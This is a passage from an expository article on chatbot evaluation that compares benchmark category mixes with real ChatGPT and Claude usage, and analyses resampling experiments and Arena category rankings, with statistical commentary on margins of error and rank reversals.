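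OpenAI's categories are broad. A later study, also titled *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), applied them to conversations that users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan had donated. It points out that "seeking information" covers symptoms of illness, celebrity trivia and points of law. A model could be good at one of these and bad at another, so even a test set that matched OpenAI's category shares exactly could poorly reflect what people ask.

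### What people ask Claude

Anthropic publishes similar figures for its chatbot, Claude, in its Economic Index. For the latest edition, from June 2026, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations throughout the spring from Claude's chat and from Cowork, its tool for longer office tasks. A classifier sorted them by what Claude produced. The most common outputs were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). Written deliverables of all kinds made up about a third of conversations, and code and other technical work about a sixth. Maths, one of more than 30 output types, is most typical of coursework, but its share isn't among the headline figures.

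The March edition put coding's share much higher. Anthropic (2026) matched conversations from one week of February 2026 to a US government list of job tasks, and 35% of those on Claude's website fell under "computer and mathematical" occupations. Despite the name, most of these conversations were about coding. Different labels explain part of the gap between the March figure of about a third and the June figure of about a sixth. If a programmer asks why a script fails, the conversation is a computing task under the March scheme but may be an explanation under the June one. The samples also differ, since the June figures include Cowork.

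With these caveats, the shares compare as follows:

| | Maths | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 3% | 6% | |
| MT-Bench | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Arena-Hard 2.0, hard prompts | 49% | 51% | separate set |
| Arena, mid-2025 | 7% | 26% | 12% (creative only) |
| ChatGPT, 2024–25 | 3% | 4% | 36%, falling to 24% |
| Claude, spring 2026 | | about 17% | about 33% |

AlpacaEval's shares of maths and coding prompts, which Lin and colleagues criticised as too low, are close to those of ChatGPT's consumer users. Arena's share of coding prompts is about six times ChatGPT's. None of the test sets closely matches ChatGPT or Claude usage in every column.

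The companies' figures are hard to compare because their methods differ. According to *Where can AI be used?* (2026), Anthropic sorts conversations into detailed job tasks, Microsoft sorts those with its Copilot into broader work activities, and OpenAI uses both work activities and its own 24 categories. Each company uses its own model or a partner's to do the sorting. Outsiders can't easily check the results. In *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, Guo quotes Anka Reuel, a researcher at Stanford, as saying that "there is no independent source to corroborate" them. Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, which pools seven sets of conversations collected with users' consent.

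### Should a test set copy the mix of use?

One reason to draw test prompts at random from what people ask chatbots is that the average score, with every prompt counted equally, then estimates how well a model would handle the next request. This average also needs no further choice of weights, and a developer can't improve it much by working on a skill that few users need.

Lin and colleagues followed this principle only in part. They removed non-English, toxic, very short and very long requests from WildChat, the log of chatbot conversations behind WildBench. Three language models then rated the difficulty of the remaining tasks, and the researchers dropped those that all three rated easy before sampling. WildBench therefore roughly copies the log's mix of categories, but its tasks are harder than typical ones.

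To support this design, the WildBench paper compares several test sets with Arena's ranking on hard English prompts. For the six strongest models, the correlation was 0.98 for WildBench's pairwise score, 0.91 for Arena-Hard and 0.89 for the length-controlled AlpacaEval. This is weak support for copying the mix, because six models are very few and the test sets also differ in their judging instructions and reference models. Across all 14 models, WildBench's single-answer ratings matched the order of Arena's ranking slightly less well than Arena-Hard did (0.943 against 0.965), although they came from the same tasks as the pairwise score. A ranking on hard prompts also can't show which test set best predicts how models do on ordinary ones.

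A more basic difficulty is deciding which users' prompts a test set should resemble. Anthropic found that WildChat skews towards casual and creative use, unlike conversations with Claude. Other public logs also differ from WildChat. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) labelled three public logs with the same scheme, which allows several labels per conversation. Requests for advice appeared in 29% of WildChat conversations and 57% of those in ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share. Role-play appeared in 3% of WildChat conversations and 9% of those in a log from LMSYS.

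The mix also changes over time, even within a week. A test set that copied ChatGPT's use in July 2024 would have had 50% more writing prompts than one of the same size that copied its use a year later. Anthropic reports that personal use of Claude rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to almost 50% at weekends.

The most frequent requests aren't always the most important. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied 249,834 Claude conversations from April and May 2026. A language model rated the stakes of each task by whether the user could undo a mistake, who would see the result and how much harm an error could do. Of the conversations with a task to rate, 12% were high-stakes, but in legal and financial guidance the share was about 24%. Coursework had the lowest average stakes of the nine domains. An average that counts every request equally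 gives a contract question the same weight as a homework question, and some evaluators may reasonably want a different weighting.

### Should it favour hard or checkable prompts?

The opposite position is that a test set is meant to tell models apart, and many everyday prompts can't do that. Arena's 2025 data include more than 1,000 prompts that are only a greeting, such as "hi there". The answers to these barely differ, yet *Who Defines "Best"?* found that voters picked a winner 79% of the time. Those votes add noise to the ranking, and a test set that copied Arena's mix would include the greetings too. Arena-Hard's makers filtered out such prompts, and as noted earlier, their set separated far more pairs of models than MT-Bench did. The filter doesn't explain all of that difference, because Arena-Hard also has six times as many prompts.

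Maths prompts have the further advantage that a program or a judge with a reference answer can often check them. But if they are as rare in the test set as in everyday use, they say little about a model's ability in maths. With 500 prompts and a maths share of 3%, only 15 would be maths. For a model that gets half of them right, the standard error of its maths score, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is

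$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{15}} \approx 0.13$$

or 13 percentage points. With 247 maths prompts, as in Arena-Hard 2.0, it is about 3 points.

Over-sampling makes the plain average describe a mix of prompts that hardly anyone uses. On Arena-Hard 2.0, o3-mini ties with GPT-4.1 only when 81% of the prompts are coding or maths and the rest are creative writing. In ChatGPT use in mid-2025, technical help made up about 5% of messages and writing 24%. Counting only these two topics, the technical share is 17%, which would put GPT-4.1 ahead by about 18 points. The 18-point estimate is rough because people's writing requests are mostly for edits and emails, and GPT-4.1's lead in creative writing may not extend to them.

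The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because an evaluator can choose the number of prompts in each category separately from its weight. Suppose the target mix, the use that the evaluation is meant to represent, is 3% maths. The evaluator could still include 100 maths prompts among the 500 and then give the maths score a weight of 3%. If $t_c$ is the target share of category $c$, $n_c$ its number of prompts and $\sigma_c$ the spread of scores within it, the standard error of the weighted total is

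$$\sqrt{\sum_c \frac{t_c^2\,\sigma_c^2}{n_c}}$$

If a model succeeds on half the prompts in every category, increasing the number of maths prompts from 15 to 100 reduces the error of its maths score from 13 points to 5. The error of its total score rises only from 2.2 points to 2.4, because 400 prompts remain for the other categories.

Reweighting can correct each category's share of the score, but it doesn't change how difficult the prompts are. If all 100 maths prompts are competition problems, a weight of 3% makes them count as much as everyday maths does, but they still don't measure how well a model splits a restaurant bill. An evaluator who wants to measure performance on both ordinary and hard tasks needs prompts of both kinds in each category, although the ordinary ones will rarely distinguish between the best models.

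## Experiments that change the mix and hold the models fixed

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard differ in difficulty, judging instructions and reference model as well as in their mix of categories, so comparing a model's ranks on the two can't isolate the effect of the mix. Resampling removes these other differences. Researchers run every model once on a large pool of questions, score the answers, and then draw many smaller test sets from the pool with different shares of each category. The models, answers and scores stay the same, so a consistent difference between the results must come from the choice of questions.

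Scores still vary by chance from one draw of questions to the next. A model that gets 70% of the pool right will usually score between 67% and 73% on a random draw of 1,000 questions. Averaging over 100 such draws reduces the typical error from 1.4 points to 0.14, so even a small effect of the mix becomes visible.

### 100 simulated test sets under four sampling rules

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic*, a paper from the makers of BenchHub, the labelled collection of 54 benchmarks, reports an experiment of this kind. It first appeared in 2025, and the 2026 revision covers 15 open-weight models (downloadable by anyone) from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, Llama 3, Mistral and OLMo 3 families. The models answered 32,954 questions in English and 21,541 in Korean. A program compared most answers with a reference answer, and a model judge scored longer ones 0, 0.5 or 1.

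The researchers then drew 100 test sets of 1,000 questions under each of four rules. The first rule was to sample at random from the pool. The second was to balance six broad subjects: science, technology, humanities and social science, art and sports, culture, and social intelligence. The third and fourth were to match the subject mixes of MixEval and Chatbot Arena, respectively. The sets matched to Arena still used benchmark questions.

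The paper reports that a model's average accuracy varied with the rule by 3.39 points in English and 4.95 in Korean, averaged over the 15 models. Its tables of scores give slightly larger averages, 3.7 and 5.0 points. In these tables the largest range for any model is 5.3 points in English (Qwen3-14B) and 7.8 in Korean (OLMo 3.1 32B). These are the English scores of the eight best models, in per cent:

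| Model | Random | Balanced subjects | Arena's mix | MixEval's mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 73.4 | 70.4 | 72.7 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 72.6 | 69.3 | 74.4 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.3 | 64.2 | 67.2 | 66.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.4 | 63.8 | 66.8 | 66.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 67.3 | 64.0 | 67.8 | 65.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.4 | 63.7 | 65.8 | 64.7 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 66.2 | 62.9 | 65.8 | 66.1 |
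| Qwen3-14B | 66.2 | 60.9 | 63.8 | 63.5 |

Much of the variation comes from nearly all the models' scores rising or falling together. Moving from random to balanced sampling lowers the English scores of 14 of the 15 models by 2.5 to 5.3 points. A range of 3.39 points could therefore occur without changing the ranking.

The ranking changes only slightly across the four rules. The same eight models take the top eight places under every rule, and the bottom five never change places. OLMo 3.1 and Mistral Small move the furthest, with OLMo 3.1 third under Arena's mix and sixth under MixEval's. At most six of the 105 pairs among the 15 models change order between any two rules.

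### Why half the rank comparisons were significant

For the paper's main statistical result, the researchers took each model and each pair of rules and compared the model's 100 ranks under one rule with its 100 ranks under the other. They used the Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether one set of ranks tends to be higher, and corrected for the large number of tests. At a threshold of 1%, 53.3% of the comparisons in English and 54.4% in Korean were significant. With six pairs of rules and 15 models, that is 48 and 49 of 90 comparisons.

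A statistically significant difference in rank can still be tiny. Suppose a model comes fourth in half the runs and fifth in the other half under one rule, and fourth in three-quarters of the runs under another. This difference would easily be significant, although the average rank has changed by only a quarter of a place. With 1,000 runs per rule instead of 100, even smaller shifts would pass the threshold. The 53.3% is good evidence that the mix has some effect on many models' ranks, but the average scores are a better guide to the size of that effect.

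### How the top model changed

The most important change in English is at the top. Qwen3-Next-80B beats Qwen3-30B by about one point under three of the rules, but loses by 1.7 points under Arena's mix. Their accuracy by subject explains why:

| Subject | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-Next-80B | Qwen3-30B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 84.7 | 75.1 | 9.6 |
| Science | 82.9 | 81.6 | 1.3 |
| Humanities and social science | 69.8 | 72.3 | −2.5 |
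| Social intelligence | 53.2 | 57.7 | −4.5 |
| Culture | 64.7 | 69.8 | −5.1 |
| Art and sports | 61.0 | 66.2 | −5.2 |

Qwen3-30B trails Qwen3-Next-80B by an average of 3.2 points on the five subjects other than technology, but leads by 9.6 points on technology. If those five subjects have equal shares, the models tie when technology makes up 3.2 / (3.2 + 9.6), or 25%, of the questions. Balanced sampling gives technology only a sixth of the questions, which puts Qwen3-Next-80B ahead by 1.1 points, as in the simulation.

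Within technology, Qwen3-Next-80B is slightly ahead on coding questions, with 84.2% against 82.9% for Qwen3-30B. Qwen3-30B owes much of its overall lead in technology to questions about AI, where it scores 87.5% against 51.8%. Arena visitors ask many programming questions, so a simulation that copies only the broad share of technology replaces many of these with questions about other technical subjects. The scores under balanced sampling match plain averages of the six broad subjects, which suggests that the researchers copied the mixes at this level. Qwen3-30B might not have come first on Arena's actual prompts.

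A single test set would not always show the reversal either. If only one of the two models is right on a fifth of the questions, the gap between their scores has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points with 1,000 questions. Qwen3-30B would then score higher on nearly nine in ten test sets with Arena's mix, and Qwen3-Next-80B would score higher on about seven in ten randomly sampled test sets.

In Korean, Qwen3-Next-80B leads by at least 3.4 points under all four rules. The Korean scores vary more with the mix than the English scores do, but no other model is close enough to overtake Qwen3-Next-80B.

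### Gaps between single subjects

The simulated mixes all include every subject, which reduces the differences between them. Rankings change much more when the models are ranked on one subject at a time. Between the science ranking and the art and sports ranking, 31 of the 105 model pairs (29.5%) swap order. The median model's best and worst ranks across the six subjects are five places apart.

These swaps show the largest effect a change of mix could have, since hardly anyone would evaluate a general chatbot only on art and sports. They are about five times as common as the swaps between any two of the four mixes.

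Near-tied models often have different strengths. The researchers selected pairs whose overall accuracies were within 5 points of each other and calculated a "profile gap" for each pair, which is the average size of the category gaps regardless of sign:

$$\text{profile gap} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} |d_c|$$

where $C$ is the number of categories. The median overall gap among these pairs was 1.24 points in English, but the median profile gap was 4.70 points across subjects and 5.02 across skills (knowledge, reasoning and values). The largest profile gap across subjects was 8.46 points.

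If the categories have equal weights and the profile gap is larger than the lead, each model must be ahead in at least one category, so a different mix can reverse the ranking. Qwen3-30B and Qwen3-Next-80B are a typical pair, with a profile gap of 4.7. Part of any profile gap is sampling error, however, because taking absolute values prevents chance differences from cancelling out.

Maths produces some of the widest gaps. Llama 3 70B scores 30.8% on maths questions, while Gemma 3 12B, a much smaller model, scores 65.1%. In the humanities and social sciences, Llama leads 68.7% to 64.3%. On a test set with only these two categories, Gemma would overtake Llama once maths passed 11% of the questions, which is less than its share in MT-Bench. In science as a whole, Llama trails by only 3.6 points because it is ahead in physics, chemistry, biology and statistics, so the broad category nearly hides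 the gap in maths.

Some of the maths scores are suspiciously low, though. Mistral Small gets 25.2%, while the much smaller Ministral 8B gets 47.5%. The program that scored short answers required a match with the reference and marked a response wrong if it found no final answer, so some models may have lost points for how they formatted their answers. If Llama's true deficit in maths were 10 points instead of 34, the crossover share would be 31%. Formatting caused a much larger problem in Korean, where the program at first found no answer in 98% of the responses from Gemma 3 4B. An improved version reduced this to about 1% and left the models' rankings almost unchanged.

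The choice of questions within maths also affects how models rank. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the open model OLMoE on questions from the test set of MATH, a maths benchmark, to imitate a model that had seen the answers in advance. OLMoE then came first of five models on MATH with 84%, compared with 31% for Qwen3-8B. But on a mix of nine maths benchmarks, it scored 22% and came fourth.

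### Choosing a model for a particular use

The BenchHub researchers also built test sets for five imagined applications. For an English legal chatbot, they averaged accuracy on law questions, on reasoning questions and on questions that call for a longer answer, with equal weights. Qwen3-30B came first with 70.7%, ahead of Qwen3-Next-80B with 69.8%. Qwen3-Next-80B had come first under balanced sampling, so a company that relied on that ranking would have picked a different model.

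It isn't clear that the company would have picked a worse model. On the law questions alone, Qwen3-Next-80B scores 66.8% and Qwen3-30B 63.8%, while Llama 3 70B beats both with 67.7%. Qwen3-30B wins the legal test because it leads Qwen3-Next-80B by 74.4% to 68.2% on the reasoning questions, which come from every subject, including maths. If law made up about half of the score instead of a third, the two Qwen models would tie. The weights are the researchers' guess at what a legal chatbot needs, and a lawyer might reasonably give law more weight.

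This calculation is approximate because the paper's tables don't fully agree with each other. In an application that combines science and technology, Qwen3-Next-80B comes first with 71.7%. But it scores 81.6% in science and 75.1% in technology, and no average of those could be as low as 71.7%. Qwen3-30B also scores higher than Qwen3-Next-80B in both subjects, yet ranks below it in the combined application. The researchers must have used different questions or a different scoring run for at least one of the tables.

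The mix for a Korean maths tutor was 60% maths and statistics, 30% Korean culture and 10% education. Qwen3-Next-80B stayed first, but its lead over Qwen3-32B fell from 3.9 points under balanced sampling to 0.1. Qwen3-4B, one of the smallest models, rose from ninth place to fifth. The top-ranked model changed in two of the five applications, the legal chatbot and a Korean counselling agent.

### From accuracy to preference

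BenchHub measures whether answers are correct, whereas a chat evaluation measures which answer people or judges prefer. If a judge cared only about correctness and counted ties as half a win, a model's win rate would be 50% plus half its lead in accuracy. Qwen3-30B's 9.6-point lead in technology would give it a win rate of about 55%. Real judges also choose between two correct answers, often on style or length, so two models with the same accuracy can have very different win rates.

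BenchHub's six subjects also don't include everyday writing, so the experiment can show what happens when science replaces the humanities, but not when maths problems replace requests to improve an email.

Labelling errors add further uncertainty. The researchers checked that their results withstand error rates of up to 1.5%, but the labeller's error rate for subjects is far higher. Mislabelled questions make the categories more alike, so the true gaps between subjects may be larger than the measured ones.

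### Reweighting votes from Arena

Several studies from 2026 use votes from Arena, which measure preference. They mostly use the 140,000 conversations that LMArena released in 2025. None builds new test sets with more or less maths, as BenchHub's method could, but each gives some evidence of how preferences differ between groups of prompts.

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) ranked the top 20 models separately in each of the 20 largest prompt categories. Seven different models came first in at least one category. Gemini 2.5 Pro led ten categories, and an earlier preview of it led two large ones that together had 30% of the votes. GPT-4o led three categories with 20% of the votes. The paper identifies the categories only by number, so these results can't show which model was best at maths. It also gives no margins of error for the category leaders, so some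 of the leads may be due to chance.

The researchers then simulated users whose preferences clustered around these category rankings, and tested whether a leaderboard's top *k* models represented those users fairly. The top *k* failed if more than 1/*k* of users preferred some excluded model to all *k*. When users' preferences stayed close to their category's ranking, the top four and top five of the Bradley–Terry ranking both failed.

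The category leaders suggest why. The Gemini preview ranked only sixth overall in the simulation, although it led categories with 30% of the votes. Grok 3 came third overall without leading any category. A pooled ranking can therefore favour a model that is fairly good everywhere over one that is best for a large minority. The harm would be small here, because the final version of Gemini 2.5 Pro was already at the top. The simulation keeps the category shares fixed, so it doesn't show how the ranking would respond to a different mix.

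Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, let the shares vary. They replaced the ranking with a lottery, which gives each model a probability of being picked. They chose the lottery with the highest worst-case win rate across all mixes within a set distance of the real one. Their main experiments grouped votes by the language of the prompt or the ethnicity of the voter, rather than by task category. But they also grouped about 13,000 votes on Search Arena, a site for comparing AI search tools, by whether the user wanted to look up a fact, combine information, get a recommendation or get an analysis.

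As the permitted change in the mix grew, the lottery spread its probability over more models. Khalaf and colleagues prove that if one model beats all others in every group, the lottery always picks it. The spread therefore suggests that no single search tool was best for all four purposes, although noise in the votes may explain some of it.

By contrast, the portfolio study by Moondra and colleagues found that separate rankings for each task predicted votes hardly better than the overall ranking. One likely reason is that Arena's task labels include broad qualities such as problem-solving, specificity and real-world use, as well as maths and code. A ranking based on a label that covers a large share of all votes will resemble the overall one.

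Group size may also explain part of the much better results for language. The study includes groups with as few as 50 votes, and a ranking of dozens of models can fit 50 votes almost perfectly without being reliable. Moondra and colleagues tested the overall ranking on the same votes they had used to fit it. If they did the same for the language rankings, the smallest groups would look much more predictable than they are. Random groups of votes didn't produce the same effect, which is evidence that the language differences are real, but a test on unseen votes would be more convincing.

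In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) changed the mix of prompts most directly. They sorted Arena prompts into 30 clusters of similar messages and fitted a separate strength for each of five models in each cluster. They then rescaled these strengths so that the models' averages were spaced 0.005 apart. A program searched for the mix that would most mislead a simple ranking method. It could give each cluster between one fifth and five times its real share, but it had to keep every model's average strength unchanged.

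The true ranking therefore couldn't change, and the experiment tested whether the method could still find it. With Arena's real mix, one comparison per prompt was enough. With the hardest mixes, the method needed 96 comparisons of the same two models on the same prompt. With 32, it never found the right order in 4,000 simulations, even with 10 million prompts in each. A single vote per prompt can measure only the average chance of winning, which differs from average strength, and collecting more prompts doesn't correct this.

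Arena normally gets one vote per prompt, so a change of mix could in principle reverse the ranking of two models there even if their average strengths did not change. But Aiyer and Shao chose their mix to disrupt the ranking, and the models in their experiment were almost tied. A difference of 0.005 in strength gives the better model a 50.1% chance of winning.

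## Category rankings on live leaderboards

On Arena, some models have ranked very differently from one category to another. This happened without the artificial mix of prompts that Aiyer and Shao needed to make their ranking method produce misleading results.

### Llama 3 70B and o1-mini in 2024

Meta's open-weight model Llama 3 70B came close to the top of Arena's English ranking within weeks of its release in April 2024. LMSYS's *What's up with Llama 3?*, published that May, covers votes comparing it with five leading models: Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and three versions of GPT-4 Turbo. Excluding ties, Llama 3 won between 47.7% and 51.3% of the votes against each model, and 49.6% of all 5,615 votes.

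Llama 3's results varied much more by type of prompt. On open-ended creative requests, such as the first chapter of a novel, it won about 60% of the votes. Maths and translation were among its worst topics. GPT-4 Turbo scored 1,000 prompts on the seven difficulty criteria that Li and colleagues had used to build Arena-Hard. Llama 3's win rate fell from over 50% on prompts that met few of the criteria to the low 40s on those that met most. A test set of hard technical prompts would therefore have put Llama 3 clearly behind models it tied with on Arena.

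The 60% figure is probably a little too high. It comes from a decision tree, a program that splits the prompts wherever the win rate changes most, so luck explains part of the results in the most extreme groups. LMSYS also checked whether repeated prompts explained Llama 3's success, but removing them changed each win rate by at most 1.4 points. Llama 3's answers were friendlier and more excited in tone than its rivals', and slightly more so in the comparisons it won. Tone may matter less for an equation than for a story, because an equation has a correct answer.

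Later in 2024, Arena's *Definitions, Methods, and Insights* extended this kind of analysis to other models. A language model sorts each prompt with a checklist. Asking for the derivative of a given function counts as maths, but asking what a derivative is doesn't. A request for a thank-you email counts as creative writing only if it asks for, say, a sarcastic one.

OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model trained to reason before answering, did much better on maths and hard prompts than in other categories, and did poorly at creative writing. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was exceptionally good at creative writing for a leading model, but weak at coding.

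### MiniMax-M1 and the Claude models in 2025

*Who Defines "Best"?* compares ranks across many more categories, using 135,634 votes on 53 models from April to July 2025. It ranks the models by win rate within each of 53 topics and calculates the Spearman correlation between each topic's ranking and the overall ranking. This correlation is 1 for identical rankings and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

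| Topic | Correlation with overall ranking |
|---|---|
| Applied engineering, home maintenance, server and storage | over 0.93 each |
| Simple queries and quick facts | 0.76 |
| Web front end | 0.70 |
| Data processing and analysis | 0.60 |

None of the eight Claude models covered by the votes ranked in the overall top 20, but three ranked in the top five for data processing. When the researchers asked a language model to explain these wins, it mostly credited Claude's precision with structured data. Few Arena prompts need that precision, so it has little effect on a model's overall rank.

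Maths produced the largest change for a single model, although it isn't among the three topics with the lowest correlations. MiniMax-M1, from the Chinese company MiniMax, ranked 19th overall but first in maths, with 138 wins and 30 losses, a win rate of 82% with a margin of error of about 6 points. This was more than eight standard errors above its win rate on other topics. Even among the 2,809 such differences for 53 models and 53 topics, chance alone would almost never produce one above five standard errors.

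MiniMax-M1's strength in maths was therefore real, but its exact rank is less certain because it is based on plain win rates, which don't correct for the strength of each model's opponents. MiniMax-M1 also ranked only fourth for the accuracy of its maths answers. When only one of two answers was correct, voters chose it just 74% of the time, so how MiniMax-M1 explained its solutions probably helped it win votes.

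The correlations also need some caution because the researchers smoothed the win rates to reduce noise in small samples. If the smoothing pulls each rate towards the model's overall win rate, topics with few samples will match the overall ranking almost automatically. That could be why subjects as different as home maintenance and server storage both have correlations above 0.93.

### How uncertain a category rank is

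*Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* gives margins of error for the ranks themselves. It uses ten models and the same 2025 data, in which each prompt can carry any of ten tags, such as maths, code, creative writing or problem-solving. The Bradley–Terry strength of model $m$ on a prompt $x$ is

$$\theta_m(x) = \beta_{0m} + \sum_{k=1}^{10} x_k\,\beta_{km}$$

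where $x_k$ is 1 if the prompt has tag $k$ and 0 otherwise. The first term is the model's strength on a prompt without tags, and each $\beta_{km}$ is the amount that one tag adds or subtracts.

The researchers measured the uncertainty of each rank by calculating a confidence interval for the gap between every pair of models and counting the gaps that were clearly above or below zero. On maths, six models were clearly better than Google's Gemma 3 and none clearly worse, so its rank lies between 7 and 10. The table gives the estimated ranks for prompts with a single tag, with 95% intervals in brackets.

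| Model | Maths | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Max | 1 (1–7) | 6 (1–10) |
| Grok 4 | 2 (1–7) | 2 (1–6) |
| ChatGPT-4o | 3 (1–7) | 4 (1–7) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 (1–7) | 5 (1–8) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5 (1–8) | 1 (1–7) |
| Mistral Small | 6 (1–8) | 10 (6–10) |
| o3 | 7 (2–10) | 7 (2–10) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8 (5–10) | 8 (5–10) |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 9 (7–10) | 9 (6–10) |
| Gemma 3 | 10 (7–10) | 3 (1–7) |

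Any of six models could be first in maths, and any of six in creative writing. Every model's rank intervals for the two categories overlap, but that doesn't prove the model is equally good at both. Gemma 3's intervals overlap only at rank 7, so its seven-place difference between the categories is the most likely to be real.

The ranks in the maths column are for prompts tagged only as maths, which are unusual because most maths problems also call for problem-solving or technical accuracy. This may be why o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, came only seventh, although it ranked highest of the ten on Arena's maths ranking of November 2026.

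The researchers found clearer reversals when they combined tags. On complex coding prompts with six tags, Qwen-Max ranked second (interval 1–3) and Grok 4 ranked last. On creative prompts with four tags, Qwen-Max fell to ninth (4–10) and Grok 4 ranked first. Grok 4's interval covered only one rank in both cases. But these results assume that the effects of the tags simply add up, and the intervals don't allow for that assumption being wrong. The researchers also treated each turn of a long conversation as an independent vote, which probably makes the intervals too narrow.

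### Two leading models in November 2026

Arena's current rankings include a pair of leading models that are level overall but differ in opposite directions on maths and creative writing. On 22 November, the maths ranking from Arena (2026) covered 410 models and 726,401 votes. Creative writing had about twice as many votes, and the overall ranking had 9.2 million. These are the scores of five models near the top of all three:

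| Model | Overall | Maths | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1,520 | 1,537 | 1,521 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1,512 | 1,530 | 1,504 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,507 | 1,518 | 1,518 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1,502 | 1,530 | 1,492 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,502 | 1,509 | 1,525 |

Only the gaps within a column are meaningful, because Bradley–Terry scores measure differences between models and not absolute ability.

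Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 tie at 1,502 overall. Fable 5.1 leads by 21 points on maths, where it ranks second and Fable 5.2 ranks tenth. Fable 5.2 leads by 33 points on creative writing, where it ranks first and Fable 5.1 ranks ninth. These leads imply win rates of only about 53% in maths and 55% in creative writing. The crossover formula works well for gaps this small, even with Bradley–Terry scores. On a test set with only these two categories, the models would tie if maths made up 33 / (33 + 21), or 61%, of the prompts.

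The November pages don't show margins of error, but Arena's creative writing ranking of 3 March 2026 does. A model with 5,602 votes had a margin of ±9 points, one with 1,144 votes had ±18, and one with 566 votes had ±26. Newer models often have few votes, and four of the top five in March had fewer than 1,250.

Suppose each Fable model had 1,144 votes on creative writing and half as many on maths. The margin of error on the gap between them would then be about 25 points for creative writing and 37 for maths. Fable 5.2's 33-point lead in creative writing would exceed its margin, but Fable 5.1's 21-point lead in maths would not. The 54-point change in the gap from one category to the other would also exceed its margin of about 45.

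So Fable 5.2 is probably better than the other model at creative writing, but there is little evidence that it is worse at maths. The sharpest contrast found among many pairs of models also tends to be larger than the true difference because of chance.

Gemini 4 Carbon leads Arena overall and is fourth for creative writing, but it isn't in the top 15 for maths. It may be weaker at maths, or it may not yet have enough maths votes to appear in that ranking.

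### Where the earlier specialists rank now

The same rankings also provide a check on the older results. These are the November 2026 ranks of models that stood out in earlier comparisons:

| Model | Overall (of 427) | Maths (of 410) | Creative writing (of 425) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 248 | 216 | 273 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (002) | 228 | 231 | 179 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 215 | 163 | 231 |
| GPT-4.1 | 152 | 202 | 112 |
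| Gemma 3 27B | 211 | 237 | 191 |
| Llama 3 70B | 316 | 301 | 303 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 214 | 208 | 223 |

o1-mini still ranks much higher in maths than in creative writing, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemma 3 still show the opposite pattern.

o3-mini and GPT-4.1 are the clearest case of a reversal. On Arena-Hard 2.0, where a model judges the answers, o3-mini led on coding and maths but trailed on creative writing. On Arena, where people vote, GPT-4.1 is 63 places ahead overall. It trails o3-mini by 39 places in maths and leads by 119 in creative writing. In the middle of the March ranking, a difference of 119 places was worth more than 100 points, and one of 39 places about 35 points. Models with several thousand votes had margins of about 10 points, so both differences are probably real.

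Two of the earlier results look weaker. Llama 3 now ranks about the same in both categories, and on creative writing it is below Claude 3 Opus and all three versions of GPT-4 Turbo. The 2024 analysis used only Llama 3's first few weeks of votes and five opponents. Arena can now also adjust its scores for the length and formatting of answers, which may have changed the order.

MiniMax-M1 no longer stands out in maths either. Several models from the same 2025 data now rank above it in Arena's maths category, including o3, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2. Its first place in *Who Defines "Best"?* came from 168 votes, with no correction for which opponents it faced, and the topic there covers different prompts from Arena's category. MiniMax-M1 may well have been unusually good at algebra, but it probably wasn't the best model for maths prompts in general.

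### Why most rankings still agree

Most models hold similar positions across the category rankings. In 2024, Arena compared these rankings by Kendall correlation, which is the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, and described all the correlations as "relatively high". The maths, coding and hard-prompt rankings resembled one another more than they resembled the creative-writing ranking. The instruction-following ranking was closest to the overall one.

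Labelling errors may have raised some of these correlations. In tests, one in three prompts that Arena's classifier labelled as creative writing were not creative writing according to the reference labels. If many votes in the creative writing category came from other kinds of prompts, its ranking would look more like the others than it should.

Even so, the November 2026 rankings broadly agree. For 19 models spaced roughly 20 places apart on the maths ranking, the Spearman correlation between the maths and creative writing rankings is 0.95.

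Results on automatically scored benchmarks follow a similar pattern. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to scores on dozens of tests. This method finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum that captures the most of what remains, and so on. The first component accounted for about half the variation. Its main weights were all positive and similar in size, so a model that did well on one test usually did well on the others.

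The second component was much smaller, barely larger than random data would be expected to produce. It contrasted tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer, with tests of vision and the hardest problems in FrontierMath, an advanced maths benchmark. Claude models were at the agent end and GPT-5 was at the other. Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence that skills can develop separately, because Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding and its models were not exceptional at advanced maths.

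That contrast may not apply to current models or everyday maths. Seven of the top ten models on Arena's maths ranking in November 2026 were Claude models. The analysis can't show whether maths and creative writing are separate skills, because none of the main tests in either component is devoted to creative writing. Epoch AI also filled in missing scores using those of similar models, which may make the tests appear more closely related than they are.

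Even with a strong general factor, two models can swap ranks between categories, because a correlation across hundreds of models mostly reflects the large differences between weak and strong ones. In March, creative writing scores on Arena spanned 555 points, from 932 to 1,487. In November, the top ten models were within 35 points of each other. A category gap of 30 points won't change whether a 2026 model beats one from 2023, but it can move a leading model from tenth place to first.

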